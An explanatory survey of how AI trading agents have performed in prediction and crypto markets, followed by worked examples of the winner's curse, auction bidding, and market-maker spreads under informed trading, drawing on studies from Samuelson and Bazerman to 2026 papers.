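*When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (2026) gives a result that conflicts with *Prediction Arena*. Gemini 3 traded on Kalshi for 26 days in April and May 2026, starting with $200, and gained 80%. Without its three best and three worst trades, the gain was 24%. The researchers had excluded contracts with ambiguous rules and the kinds of question that language models forecast badly, which may explain part of the difference from *Prediction Arena*. A larger account would have had more trouble finding enough contracts at good prices. In the paper's tests on past events, most models lost money.

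In *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026), four AI forecasters made simulated bets against Polymarket's prices on US economic growth in the first quarter of 2026, and all four ended with gains. When they bet, they gave the eventual outcome a higher probability than the market did. This is encouraging evidence about forecasting, but it covers only one growth figure, and the simulated bets involved no real counterparty who could decide whether to trade.

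An agent that forecasts well must still turn its forecasts into good trades. *Beyond Forecasting* (2026) tests that step alone by holding the forecasts fixed and changing only how the agent trades on them. Its results therefore can't be ranked alongside those of *Prediction Arena*, whose models had to both forecast and trade.

### Results from the second half of 2026

In September 2026, the investing app Public began letting ordinary customers' agents trade event contracts through Kalshi (Grigera Naón, 2026, *Public brings AI trading agents to prediction markets with Kalshi tie-up*).

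The broadest recent record of such agents is *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026), which covers two groups of cryptocurrency trading agents that customers set up themselves. In February and March, 3,505 agents traded real money in a market of 12 novelty coins for 21 days. From June to August, a second group traded perpetuals, which are futures contracts with no expiry date. Most of these agents used pretend money at live prices, and a few used real money. Neither group showed any ability to predict which way prices would move. The second group lost money and did worse than the retail benchmark.

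Results in other markets were mostly no better. In *LiveOption* (2026), agents traded options, which give the right to buy or sell an asset at a set price, and the typical return was negative in every task. In *Inside the Trading Loop* (Jia, Yu and colleagues, 2026), the system's practice account gained 34.5% between March 11 and August 28, while a fund that tracks the S&P 500 share index gained 14.4%. But the account used fixed fallback rules instead of the language model's judgement, so its gain is weak evidence that a model can trade.

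*LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026) replayed past share prices and news to six agents. Some of them beat the S&P 500 fund, but a simple rule that followed price trends made more than any of them. The agents earned as much without headlines as with them. They picked the right kind of news but acted on it too late to profit, presumably because other traders had already moved the price. A year of results from a single run wasn't enough to tell most of the models apart, so a customer should give little weight to a few good months from an agent.

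An agent can also learn too much from prices if someone has manipulated them. *TraderBench* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on trading cryptocurrencies at historical prices, some of which the researchers had altered with random noise or false signals. Seven models scored almost the same on the original and altered prices, apparently because they traded little or followed a fixed strategy. Gemma 3 27B scored highest on the original prices, with 63 out of 100, but only 34 when the researchers added noise.

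## Setting a reservation price when the other side knows the item's worth

An agent that makes an offer has to think further ahead than one that answers an offer, because it must work out what it would learn about the item from an acceptance before making the offer. The standard exercise comes from *The winner's curse in bilateral negotiations* (Samuelson and Bazerman, 1984). A buyer wants to acquire a company whose owner already knows the result of an oil exploration project. Depending on that result, a share is worth anything from $0 to $100 to the owner, with every value equally likely. It is always worth 50% more to the buyer, who would run the company better. The buyer makes one offer, and the owner accepts any price at or above what a share is worth to him.

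### Why every bid loses money

A buyer who bids $60 for a share loses money on average, even though the average share is worth $50 to its owner and $75 to the buyer. The owner accepts $60 only if the share is worth $60 or less to him. Those shares are worth an average of $30 to their owners and $45 to the buyer, so the buyer loses an average of $15 per purchase. Since 60% of owners accept, the average loss is $9 per offer.

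As in Akerlof's used-car market, the shares on sale at any bid *b* up to $100 are worth only 0.75*b* to the buyer on average, so the buyer loses an average of 0.25*b* on each purchase. The buyer's best bid is therefore zero, so no trade takes place and an average surplus of $25 a share is lost.

A $60 bid still makes money when the share is worth more than $40 to the owner, which is true of a third of accepted offers. A buyer who has just made $20 has little reason to suspect that the bid was a mistake.

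### A gain that doesn't depend on the value

Now suppose the buyer's only advantage is that it would save $20 a share in office costs. A share worth $30 to the owner is then worth $50 to the buyer, and one worth $90 to the owner is worth $110 to the buyer. The table compares the two cases.

| Bid | Chance of acceptance | Gain per offer if worth 50% more | Gain per offer if worth $20 more |
|---|---|---|---|
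| $20 | 20% | −$1 | +$2 |
| $40 | 40% | −$4 | $0 |
| $60 | 60% | −$9 | −$6 |
| $100 | 100% | −$25 | −$30 |

With the fixed $20 advantage, a buyer whose bid of *b* is accepted gets a share worth *b*/2 + 20 on average, for a gain of 20 − *b*/2. Multiplying by the chance of acceptance, *b*/100, gives an expected gain of (*b*/100)(20 − *b*/2), which is zero at bids of $0 and $40 and peaks halfway between them, at $20.

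The buyer's reservation price is therefore $40, the highest bid that doesn't lose money on average. An agent that worked from the average value of all shares would set it at $70. Even at the correct bid of $20, only one share in five changes hands, although every sale would create $20 of surplus.

In general, an agent should calculate the item's value conditional on acceptance:

expected gain = chance of acceptance × (average value to the buyer when the seller accepts − bid)

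To estimate what the item is worth if the seller accepts a bid, the agent lists the possible values, removes those at which the seller would refuse the bid, and averages the rest. It needs to estimate what the seller knows as well as what he wants. Suppose, in the original problem, that some owners haven't seen the exploration result and would accept $50, the average value to them. At a bid of $50, the buyer loses an average of $6.25 on each offer to an informed owner and gains an average of $25 on each offer to an uninformed one. Bidding $50 is therefore profitable on average if more than one owner in five is uninformed.

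### What a rough inspection is worth

Even imprecise information can let the buyer in the original problem bid profitably. Suppose an inspector can tell the buyer only which $20 range a share's value to the owner falls in, from $0 to $20 up to $80 to $100. If the range is $60 to $80, the buyer can bid $80, which every owner in that range accepts. The shares are worth an average of $70 to those owners and $105 to the buyer, so the buyer gains $25 on average.

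The buyer's expected gain per share from the best bid is zero in the lowest range and $5, $15, $25 and $35 in the other four. The average is $16, so the buyer should pay up to $16 a share for this inspection, even though it only narrows the value to a $20 range. When a share is worth 50% more to the buyer and the top of the range is no more than twice the bottom, the buyer should bid the top of the range so that the seller always accepts.

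A selling agent needs the same calculation if the buyer knows more. Kartik and Zhong (2026) study this case in *Lemonade from lemons*. Suppose an item is worth between $0 and $100 to an expert buyer, with every value equally likely. The item is worth two thirds as much to its owner. If the owner asks $40, only buyers who value the item at $40 or more will pay. The items they buy are worth $47 on average to the owner, who loses $7 a sale. An agent would wrongly expect a $7 profit if it compared the $40 price with $33, the item's average worth to the owner across all possible values. The owner breaks even at $50 and does best by asking $75.

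### What people bid, and how little they learn

Thaler (1988), in *The Winner's Curse*, reports that more than 90% of people given Samuelson and Bazerman's problem made a positive bid, and most bid between $50 and $75. Playing for money lowered the bids only slightly. People typically reasoned that the company was worth $50 to the owner and $75 to them, so a price in between would benefit both.

Practice helped very few people. Weiner, Bazerman and Carroll gave the problem to 69 business students 20 times, for money, and told them the company's value and their gain or loss after each round. Five learned to bid $1 or less. The others showed no sign of learning, and the average bid rose slightly in the last few rounds.

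People can learn from experience to be more cautious without learning when caution matters. In an experiment reported in *The Times They Are a-Changing*, by Araujo, Wang and Wilson, each player held an object of unknown value and, on learning its value, could swap it for a leftover one. Players gave up bad objects, so the leftovers got worse over time, and players choosing later should have been more willing to keep what they had. About a third adjusted this way. The rest changed their overall standard after bad results but applied the same standard early and late. A buyer's agent can make the same mistake by keeping one reservation price all day in a market where others take the best items first.

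### Why people get it wrong

One explanation for overbidding is that people don't think about what the seller knows. Charness and Levin (2007), in *The Origin of the Winner's Curse*, tested this by removing the seller. Participants named a bid and then picked one of 100 face-down cards, numbered 0 to 99. If the bid was at least the card's number, they paid the bid and received one and a half times that number. Even with no seller to misjudge, session averages ranged from 29 to 39, when the best bid was zero.

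The researchers then simplified the task so that half the cards were worth 0 and the rest 99. The only sensible bids were 0 and 99, and most participants saw that. Bidding 99 gave an even chance of gaining 49.5 or losing 99, so 0 was the better bid, but participants chose it only 30% to 59% of the time, depending on the session. When the researchers presented the bids to other people as lotteries, with the gains, losses and chances spelled out, 80% chose the equivalent of bidding 0.

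So most people don't want the gamble when they can see it. They have trouble imagining that their bid has succeeded and working out what that would imply about the item's worth. Charness and Levin also found that people who scored better on a test of updating probabilities made the best bid more often, as did those who got more detailed instructions. An agent that can run code can turn each bid into a lottery before comparing the bids.

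The results also suggest why practice helps so little. In the 100-card game, people who had just failed to buy were about twice as likely to raise their next bid as to lower it. After buying at a loss, most people lowered their next bid. The two reactions roughly cancelled out, and bids hardly changed over time.

### Cursed equilibrium and the opposite mistake

Eyster and Rabin formalised this error in 2005 as cursed equilibrium. A fully cursed player correctly predicts how often others will take each action, but ignores the link between their actions and what they know. In the company problem, a fully cursed buyer knows that a bid of *b* succeeds *b*% of the time, but expects every company it buys to be worth the overall average of $75. The buyer therefore maximises (*b*/100)(75 − *b*) and bids $37.50. It expects to gain $14 per offer but loses $3.50 on average.

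This is close to the average bids in Charness and Levin's card game, but lower than most bids in the original experiment, so cursedness can't be the whole explanation. The model also allows partial cursedness, in which a player gives some weight to the correct calculation. A buyer who weights the correct and cursed calculations equally still bids $30, and one who puts 90% of the weight on the correct calculation bids about $11.50.

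Cohen and Li (2026), in *Cursed Rationalizability*, point out that equilibrium assumes players know how others behave. That is most plausible for experienced players, but they often make the inference mistake less. Cohen and Li drop the equilibrium assumption and find that assuming only the mistake gives much the same predictions in several well-known experiments. In their preferred interpretation, a cursed player treats a common-value problem as a private-value one. She considers what the item is worth to her and what the other side will do, but doesn't connect the two.

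Such a player can also bid too little. Cohen and Li show this with three treatments from a 1994 experiment by Holt and Sherman. In each treatment, a computer played the seller, and the company was worth 50% more to the buyer than to the seller. The treatments differed in the range of possible values.

| Value to the seller | Best bid | Fully cursed bid | Average bid observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.50 to $6.00 | $3.00 | $3.56 | $3.78 |
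| $0.50 to $1.00 | $1.00 | $0.81 | $0.74 |
| $1.00 to $3.00 | $2.00 | $2.00 | $2.03 |

The error changes direction because a cursed buyer misjudges the companies she would gain by bidding slightly more. Those companies belong to owners who would only just have refused the lower bid. In the first treatment, a buyer who raises a bid of $3.00 by a cent gains companies worth about $4.50 to her. A cursed buyer expects to gain average ones, worth $5.63, and so bids too much. In the second treatment, the companies gained near a bid of $1.00 are the best in the range, worth about $1.50 to the buyer. The cursed buyer again expects average ones, now worth $1.13, and so bids too little.

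The best bid earns 12.5 cents per offer in every treatment, while the average observed bid would earn about 9 cents in either of the first two, so both errors cost the buyer about 3.5 cents per offer. Telling an agent to bid lower whenever the seller knows more would help in the first treatment and do harm in the second.

### More rivals, worse news

In a common-value auction, an agent that wins can infer that the other bidders probably had lower estimates of the item's value. Suppose several agents bid for a pallet of used servers that would be worth the same to any of them. Each has its own estimate, which is equally likely to be anywhere within $1,000 of the true value. The estimates are right on average, but the highest is usually too high, and the agent that holds it wins if all the agents follow similar strategies.

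With *n* bidders, the highest estimate exceeds the true value by an average of $1,000 × (*n* − 1)/(*n* + 1). An agent whose estimate is $5,000 should therefore expect the servers to be worth $4,667 if it wins against one rival, $4,400 against three rivals, and $4,250 against six. If every agent bids $500 below its estimate, the winner on average gains $167 with one rival, breaks even with two, and loses $250 with six.

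The agent's reservation price should fall as rivals join. But in a first-price auction, where the winner pays its own bid, more competition is also a reason to bid closer to the reservation price, so the effect on the agent's best bid is less obvious. In the standard model, if everyone reasons correctly, the two effects nearly cancel for estimates well inside the possible range. Each agent bids almost $1,000 below its estimate, and slightly lower as rivals join. The winner's average profit is about $400 with four bidders and $250 with seven.

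The correction also grows with the error in the estimates. Bazerman and Samuelson (1983), in *I Won the Auction But Don't Want the Prize*, identified the same two factors, the number of bidders and uncertainty about the value. They auctioned jars of coins and other objects, each worth $8, to business students. Thaler reports that the students' average estimate was $5.13, but the average winning bid was $10.01.

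Thaler also describes experiments by Kagel and Levin in which small groups made about 65% of the profit that theory predicted. Groups of six or seven lost 88 cents an auction when they should have gained $4.68, because people bid more aggressively against more rivals. Construction managers who bid for contracts at work did no better than students in a similar experiment. The researchers concluded that the managers relied on rules of thumb from their trade that didn't apply in the experiment.

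The evidence from real auctions is less clear. One study of 1,223 oil and gas leases in the Gulf of Mexico, sold between 1954 and 1969, found an average loss of about $192,000 a lease. Another, with different assumptions about interest rates and oil prices, found that the firms made a profit overall. Even so, 12 of the 18 firms and consortiums in that study would have earned more by cutting all their bids by a constant proportion.

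In auctions, the mistake can also make bidders bid too high or too low. Cohen and Li discuss an experiment by Avery and Kagel in which an item was worth the sum of two numbers between 1 and 4, and each of two bidders saw one of them. It was a second-price auction, where the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. A cursed bidder bids her own number plus 2.5, the average of the unseen number. In the symmetric equilibrium, each bidder bids twice her own number, because her exact bid matters only when the rival's bid is close to it, which means the rival has seen a similar number. Compared with this equilibrium, the cursed bidder bids too high when her number is below 2.5 and too low when it is above 2.5.

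A bidder who sees 1.5 should therefore bid 3, and one who sees 3.5 should bid 7. Inexperienced bidders averaged about 4.3 and 6.6, too high in the first case and too low in the second. Experienced bidders did only slightly better, averaging 4.0 and 6.7.

In another treatment, one bidder was known to value the item at 1 more than the other. The disadvantaged bidder should then bid very cautiously, because winning against a rival who has reason to pay more suggests that the rival saw a low number. In theory the advantaged bidder always wins, but in practice advantaged bidders won only 62% to 71% of the time.

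### AI bidders and the winner's curse

For *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran common-value auctions in which every bidder was a copy of GPT-4o, a model from 2024. They told each bidder to maximise its expected profit. The item was worth between 20 and 29, and each bidder saw an estimate that could be wrong by up to 20 in either direction. The table shows how the winners did.

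| Bidders | First-price: average profit | First-price: winners who gained | Second-price: average profit | Second-price: winners who gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −2.54 | 24% | +1.30 | 58% |
| 5 | −4.40 | 6% | +0.07 | 46% |
| 6 | −5.46 | 4% | −2.82 | 18% |
| 7 | −5.55 | 0% | −2.83 | 12% |

GPT-4o had the same weakness as people, and it did worse as the number of bidders grew. No bidder knew more or reasoned better than the others, so they lost money because they failed to account for what winning implied about the item's value. The second-price rule protected them when there were fewer bidders, because the winner pays only the second-highest bid, but with six or more bidders that bid was usually too high as well.

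Shah and colleagues tested four other models, measuring how far their bids were from the theoretical benchmark. The newest was GPT-5-mini, a small reasoning model from August 2025. In private-value auctions, its average error was 0.1% under first-price rules and 0.2% under second-price rules. In common-value auctions, the errors were 30% and 15%, compared with 60% and 41% for GPT-4o and 48% and 18% for people.

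The contrast fits Cohen and Li's description of a bidder who can handle private values but misses the link to what others know. But it rests on only 30 bids in each common-value format. The measure also counts both bids that are too low and bids that are too high, so it doesn't show that GPT-5-mini lost money.

A search found no similar tests of models released in 2026. Models from that year usually found the right answer in the easier versions of Galanis's markets, but they could learn from prices that other traders had already set. A bidder has to reason from a win that hasn't happened yet, which people find harder than learning from something they have seen.

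The November 2026 study *Budget, Readout or Reasoning?* gave six small reasoning models 432 bidding problems based on eBay prices and a simulated advertising market. But it supplied the forecasts the models needed, so they didn't have to infer anything about the item's value from winning.

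## Setting a bid-ask spread and trade size against informed traders

Unlike a bidder, a market maker has to set two prices at once, before it knows whether the next trader will buy or sell. The method comes from Glosten and Milgrom's *Bid, Ask and Transaction Prices in a Specialist Market* (1985). The ask should equal the item's average worth when someone buys it, and the bid should equal its average worth when someone sells it.

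If a competitive market maker has no costs and is indifferent to risk, it expects to break even on each trade, because a rival would undercut a higher ask or outbid a lower bid. Any spread therefore comes from adverse selection alone.

### Deriving the two quotes

Suppose a contract will pay either $100 or nothing, with equal chance. Traders arrive one at a time and buy or sell one contract each. One trader in five knows the outcome, and buys if the contract will pay and sells if it won't. The other four are uninformed and equally likely to buy or sell.

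If the contract will pay, all the informed traders and half of the uninformed ones buy, so the chance that the next trader buys is 20% + 40% = 60%. If it won't pay, only uninformed traders buy, and the chance is 40%. The two outcomes were equally likely beforehand, so after a purchase the probability that the contract pays is 60/(60 + 40), or 60%, and the break-even ask is $60. After a sale the probability is 40%, and the break-even bid is $40.

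Out of 100 traders, about 40 are uninformed buyers, who each pay $60 for a contract worth $50 on average, so the market maker gains $400 from them. About 10 are informed buyers, who each pay $60 for a contract worth $100, so the market maker loses $400 to them.

For any probability *p* that the contract pays and any informed share *q*, the quotes are:

ask = 100 × *p*(1 + *q*) / [*p*(1 + *q*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)]

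bid = 100 × *p*(1 − *q*) / [*p*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *p*)(1 + *q*)]

At even odds, the spread equals the informed share multiplied by the range of possible values. *The Privacy Subsidy in Glosten-Milgrom* (2026) uses this form of the result. With 10% informed, the market maker quotes $45 and $55, and with 40% it quotes $30 and $70. The spread also widens as the informed traders' information improves. If they were right only 80% of the time, a 20% informed share would justify a spread of $12 instead of $20.

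### Revising the quotes after each trade

After someone buys at $60, the market maker's estimate is $60, and it recalculates both quotes from there. The arithmetic is easiest in odds, the chance of payment divided by the chance of no payment. Each purchase multiplies the odds by (1 + *q*)/(1 − *q*), which is 1.5 when 20% of traders are informed, and each sale divides them by the same number.

| Trades so far | Estimate | Bid | Ask | Spread |
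|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $50.00 | $40.00 | $60.00 | $20.00 |
| One purchase | $60.00 | $50.00 | $69.20 | $19.20 |
| Two purchases | $69.20 | $60.00 | $77.10 | $17.10 |
| Three purchases | $77.10 | $69.20 | $83.50 | $14.30 |
| Two purchases and a sale | $60.00 | $50.00 | $69.20 | $19.20 |

A market maker that left its ask at $60 would lose about $9 on average on the second purchase in a row and $17 on the third. In this example, only the number of purchases minus the number of sales matters, not the order of trades.

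The spread narrows as the market maker learns. If the contract will pay, the market maker's estimate passes $95 after an average of 40 trades when 20% of traders are informed, and 150 trades when 10% are. A larger informed share makes the first few trades more expensive for uninformed traders but moves the price toward the contract's true value sooner.

The ask already reflects what a purchase reveals, so the price doesn't tend to fall back afterwards. When a spread only covers a dealer's costs, trade prices instead bounce between the bid and the ask. Glosten and Milgrom suggest that the size of this bounce could help show how much of a spread comes from costs and how much from informed trading.

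Quotes also go out of date when nobody trades. *How Much Screening Buys a Second?* (Adadurov, Airapetian and colleagues, 2026) studies pools that trade the cryptocurrency ether on a blockchain, where a quote can stay fixed for 12 seconds while the price moves on a faster exchange. Anyone watching that exchange can trade against the old quote. Using prices from June to August 2026, the researchers calculated that updating every second instead of every 12 would remove 84.5% of the average price move that such traders can exploit. A market maker that kept to 12 seconds would have to turn away at least 84.5% of informed orders to offer the same spread as one that updated every second.

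If price changes had followed a normal distribution, the figure would have been 71.1%. But the price didn't change in 73% of seconds, so a one-second-old quote was usually still correct. An agent whose language model takes several seconds to choose a quote faces the same risk, and needs faster code to withdraw the quote when an outside price moves.

### When no spread is wide enough

So far the uninformed traders have accepted any spread. Suppose instead that half of them will give up no more than $8 to trade, and the other half no more than $15. At an ask of $60, a buyer pays $10 more than the contract's average value, so the first half leave. That leaves 20 informed and 40 uninformed traders of the original 100. The informed share is now a third, which raises the break-even ask to about $67. This is about $17 above the average value, so the remaining uninformed traders leave too. With only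 informed traders left, the lowest ask that avoids a loss is $100, and no buyer gains by paying that.

A narrower spread doesn't solve the problem. At an ask of $58, everyone still trades, but the market maker gains $320 from uninformed buyers and loses $420 to informed ones. The market closes for the same reason that Akerlof's market for used cars does.

Glosten and Milgrom also consider uninformed demand that falls steadily as the ask rises. If that demand reaches zero at $100, the break-even ask for this contract at even odds is $50/(1 − *q*). When 20% of traders are informed, the break-even ask is $62.50, slightly more than before because some uninformed buyers have left. It rises to $100 when half the traders are informed, and above that share no ask breaks even.

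A closed market tends to stay closed because the market maker learns from trades. Without them it remains as uncertain as before and has no reason to narrow the spread until the informed traders leave or the news comes out some other way. Glosten and Milgrom point out that everyone could gain if a market maker accepted losses on early trades and recovered them later. A dealer with some monopoly power could do this, but an agent with competitors probably can't, because they see the same trade prices and can base their own quotes on information that the agent took losses to get.

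### Making the price depend on size

Glosten and Milgrom let each trader buy or sell only one unit. In Kyle's *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading* (1985), traders choose how much to trade, and the price moves with the total. In the simplest version, which has one round of trading, an insider knows what a share is worth, and uninformed traders buy or sell random amounts. Market makers see only the combined order and set the price at the share's expected value given that order.

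Say the share is worth $50 on average, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of $10. The uninformed traders' combined order averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1,000 shares. Call these two standard deviations *S*, the value uncertainty, and *U*, the uninformed volume. Both follow a bell curve, and they are independent of each other. Suppose the market makers raise the price by λ dollars for every share of net buying, so that:

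price = 50 + λ × (insider's order + uninformed order)

The insider knows that the share is worth *v*. The uninformed orders average zero, so if she buys *x* shares, she expects a price of 50 + λ*x* and a profit of *x*(*v* − 50 − λ*x*). This profit is zero at *x* = 0 and at *x* = (*v* − 50)/λ, and it is highest halfway between, so she buys (*v* − 50)/(2λ) shares, or sells if this number is negative.

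The market makers know that she reasons this way. Write her order as *k*(*v* − 50), where *k* = 1/(2λ). The standard formula for estimating one quantity from another divides their covariance, which measures how far they move together, by the variance (the squared standard deviation) of the quantity observed. Here it gives:

λ = *kS*² / (*k*²*S*² + *U*²)

Replacing *k* with 1/(2λ) reduces this to λ*U*² = *S*²/(4λ), and therefore:

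λ = *S* / (2*U*)

The impact coefficient is half the ratio of value uncertainty to uninformed volume. Here it is 10/(2 × 1,000), or $0.005 per share, so net buying of 1,000 shares raises the price by $5.

If the share is worth $60, the insider buys 1,000 shares at an expected price of $55 and expects to gain $5,000. Buying 2,000 would push the expected price to $60 and reduce her expected profit to zero. Averaged over all possible share values, her profit is *SU*/2, also $5,000. The uninformed traders lose that amount on average, and the market makers break even.

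Since the insider holds back, the price reveals only part of what she knows. Observing the price halves the variance of the share's value, which lowers the standard deviation from $10 to about $7. If uninformed volume doubled to 2,000 shares, the price impact would fall to $0.0025 a share. The insider would trade twice as much and earn $10,000, and the price would be as informative as before.

### Using a size schedule

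An agent should charge more per share for larger orders, because an insider who can buy any quantity at one price has no reason to limit the order's size. With the numbers above, it should charge $51 a share for 200 shares and $55 for 1,000. It also has to revise its quotes between orders. If the price rises by 50 cents with each order, a buyer who splits 1,000 shares into ten orders of 100 pays an average of $52.75 a share. If the agent returned to its starting price every time, the buyer would pay $50.50 a share.

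In *Market Microstructure Invariance*, a later review of his 1985 model, Kyle (2023) notes that uninformed traders, too, could halve their losses by splitting their orders over a very short time, but the model assumes that they don't. He also considers it unclear how much clock time the model's single round represents. Value uncertainty and trading volume are both larger over a year than over a minute, so an agent must measure them over the same period before dividing one by the other.

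Kyle's later work allows price impact to grow with the square root of order size as well as linearly. If 1,000 shares move the price by $5, then 4,000 shares move it by $20 under the linear rule but by only $10 under the square-root rule. An agent that uses the wrong rule to extrapolate from small trades can badly misjudge the price impact of a large one.

*Price, Trade Size, and Information in Securities Markets* (Easley and O'Hara, 1987) showed that large trades should get worse prices because they are more likely to come from informed traders. If informed traders account for about 2% of small lots and 47% of large ones, as in the earlier example, the break-even asks for a contract with even odds of paying $100 would be about $51 and $74. With a gap that wide, many informed traders would switch to small lots, so the agent would need to estimate both percentages again.

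### Estimating the informed share from later prices

These formulas require an informed share, or a ratio of uncertainty to volume, which the agent has to estimate. An agent that assumes an informed share of 10% when the true share is 20% asks $55 for the contract instead of $60 and loses an average of $5 per sale.

The most direct way to estimate the share of informed traders is to measure how the price moves after each trade. With the $100 contract, an informed trader always gains $50 relative to the $50 midpoint, while an uninformed trader gains nothing on average. If the average gain across all trades is $10, the informed share is 10/50, or 20%. This estimate is noisy because each trade gains or loses the full $50. After 100 trades on separate contracts, the 95% margin of error is about 19 percentage points, and after 400 it is about 10.

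Most markets don't settle so cleanly, so traders use the markout, the change in the midpoint between bid and ask over a fixed interval. In *Public Trader Identity*, Zhai (2026) calculated ten-second markouts on Hyperliquid, a cryptocurrency exchange that publishes the account address behind every order. The July 2026 data cover 14.3 million orders that traded immediately, from 147,113 addresses. Zhai scored the 2,314 addresses that placed at least 100 such orders in the main markets in the first ten days, then followed them for another ten.

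The addresses that were costly to trade against mostly stayed that way. The rank correlation between the two periods was 0.52, about four fifths of what a perfectly stable trait would produce given the noise in the scores. The costs were concentrated in a few accounts. When Zhai sorted the addresses into 20 equal groups, adjusted markouts were flat through the fifteenth group, then rose to 3.11 basis points in the highest, or about $3 on a $10,000 trade. An agent that can recognise repeat counterparties should quote them different prices where the market allows it, because a single spread charges everyone for the costs of trading with a few.

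A positive markout doesn't prove that the trader knew anything. A large order can push the price up by itself, and a trader who keeps buying will seem to have predicted the rise. If the price soon falls back, the cause was probably temporary pressure. On Hyperliquid, the moves after trades by the top tenth of addresses grew from 1.25 basis points at half a second to 2.11 at ten seconds and were still high after five minutes, which is evidence against that explanation. Zhai doesn't rule out that repeated orders in the same direction contributed to the moves. One person can also control several addresses, and someone with a bad record can open a new one.

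Markouts can miss stale-quote losses altogether. Suppose an agent's ask is still $100 after the outside price has jumped to $101. A fast trader buys at $100, and the outside price is then as likely to fall as to rise. Adadurov and colleagues therefore measure this loss by comparing the trade price with the outside price at the moment of the trade. An agent should record both this difference and the later price move.

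An agent knows which side started each of its own trades, but it may have to guess which side started trades between others. If it guesses wrong 10% of the time, it will estimate a true informed share of 20% as 16%, because each error counts a gain as a loss.

### Estimating it from the numbers of purchases and sales

Another method uses order counts instead of prices to estimate the probability of informed trading, or PIN (Easley, Kiefer and colleagues, 1996). The model assumes that private news arrives on some days and that uninformed traders buy and sell at steady rates every day. On days with private news, informed traders add buy orders if the news is good and sell orders if it is bad. A computer then searches for the rates that best fit the daily counts of purchases and sales.

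Suppose a share normally attracts 40 purchases and 40 sales a day. On four days in ten there is private news, and 50 informed orders arrive on one side. The average day then has 20 informed orders and 80 uninformed ones:

PIN = (0.4 × 50) / (0.4 × 50 + 80) = 20%

On a day with private news, 50 of the 130 orders (38%) are informed, and on other days none are. A spread based on the 20% average is therefore too narrow on days with private news. Under the model, the dealer can correct for this by widening the spread when orders become one-sided. According to *Liquidity Premium and Investment Horizons* (2026), Easley and O'Hara showed in 1992 that an absence of trading is also informative. In this example, it lowers the probability that there is private news, so the dealer can narrow the spread.

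Easley and colleagues estimated PIN for shares on the New York Stock Exchange and found it lower for heavily traded ones. Later researchers have questioned whether PIN detects private information at all. In *Does the PIN model mis-identify private information* (2017), Duarte, Hu and Young found it no more useful than checking whether turnover was above average, and turnover rises for many reasons unrelated to private news. In *A comparison of some structural models of private information arrival* (2020), the same researchers traced the fault to uninformed trading, which varies much more than the model allows. They found two alternative models more promising.

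A faster version called VPIN measures the imbalance between purchases and sales over successive blocks of trading volume. Adadurov and colleagues report that Andersen and Bondarenko concluded that VPIN's forecasting power came largely from its link with trading activity, and that VPIN's inventors disagreed. Adadurov and colleagues also point out that one uninformed trader who splits a big order makes trading look one-sided for a while. An agent that relied on imbalance alone would then widen its spread against uninformed traders, the customers it most wants.

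Informed traders can also choose when to trade. *Do Prices Reveal the Presence of Informed Trading?* (Collin-Dufresne and Fos, 2015) studies activist investors, who buy a large stake in a company to press for changes and know their plans before the public does. On days when these investors bought, standard measures of adverse selection were lower than usual, even though their buying pushed prices up. An earlier version of the study lists PIN and Kyle's λ among the measures that moved in the wrong direction.

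The activists chose days when trading was easy and often posted their own offers for others to accept. An agent that looks for informed traders only among those who accept its quotes would miss the ones who post their own.

An agent can't infer the share of informed traders from other dealers' spreads. In the Glosten-Milgrom model, the item has one fixed value, and the spread at any given moment rises with the informed share. Roşu (2022), in *Dynamic Adverse Selection and Liquidity*, let the value keep changing and found that the long-run spread didn't depend on the informed share, because two effects cancel out. When few traders are informed, each order is less likely to carry news, but dealers also know less about the current value, so an informed order implies a bigger correction. A sudden influx of informed traders still widens the spread temporarily.

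Markouts seem a better starting point than PIN-style counts for an agent that keeps its own trading records. They measure the loss that the spread has to cover, and the agent can calculate them separately for each counterparty, order size and contract type. PIN-style counts are more useful as a warning that today's trading differs from the average.

### The risk of holding a position

Glosten and Milgrom assume that the market maker has unlimited money and stock and is indifferent to risk. A real dealer that has bought much more than it has sold can lose heavily if the price falls, even if none of its customers knew more than it did. It usually lowers both quotes so that customers buy more from it and sell less to it. Adadurov and colleagues cite the classic analyses of this inventory problem, in which the dealer's position moves the midpoint of its quotes but doesn't change the spread.

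*Optimal Quoting under Adverse Selection and Price Reading* (Barzykin, Bergault and colleagues, 2025) gives an approximate formula for the size of this shift, or skew. The skew is proportional to the position and to the price's volatility, and it grows with the dealer's dislike of risk. In the paper's example, a heavily traded currency pair has a spread of about 0.7 basis points for small trades. By the formula, a dealer that holds 50 million more than it wants should lower both quotes by about 0.26 basis points, which puts its ask 0.08 basis points above its reference price and its bid 0.59 below.

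Inventory and information often move a dealer's quotes in the same direction. After selling to a customer, a dealer raises its bid and ask both because the customer may have been informed and because the dealer now owns less than it wants. The inventory part of the increase should disappear once the dealer has bought the stock back, but the information part should stay. An agent should record the two adjustments separately, because a single running adjustment would mix them up.

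### Quotes that reveal the dealer's position

Other traders can infer from a skewed quote whether the dealer wants to buy or sell, much as a seller can infer a buyer's limit from its shrinking concessions. Barzykin and colleagues call this "price reading," and dealers call the traders who do it "skew sniffers." When a dealer lowers both quotes, these traders infer that it holds more than it wants. They may sell first, which pushes the price down while the dealer still holds its position.

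Barzykin and colleagues study a dealer that can show different prices to different groups of clients. Because price readers make any position riskier, the dealer should widen its spread for everyone, even when it holds no position. It should also skew its prices more for clients in general, to get rid of a position sooner, but less for the price readers themselves, so that its prices reveal less to them. If price readers trade often, the dealer should not cut their skew as much, because an attractive price can get them to take on much of its position.

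The researchers compared three strategies in 100,000 simulated trading sessions of just under three hours each. A dealer that ignored price readers earned less than it would have without them, at about the same risk. A dealer that showed them unskewed prices recovered the lost profit but took on much more risk, especially when price readers did most of the trading. A dealer using the calculated strategy earned more than the one that ignored price readers and also reduced its risk. This strategy worked best when price readers were a small part of the market.

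In the same model, some informed clients act on slow signals about moves of dozens of basis points and will trade at almost any reasonable price. A dealer should quote them a wider spread but shouldn't necessarily avoid them. Suppose a dealer holds 50 million and such a client buys 1 million from it. The dealer probably loses on the 1 million, but it learns which way the price is likely to go, and if the price rises, it gains on the other 49 million. The researchers compare this to paying for a subscription to the client's signal. *Market Informedness and Market-Maker Profitability* (2026) also found in simulations that market makers' profits tended to rise as the market became better informed.

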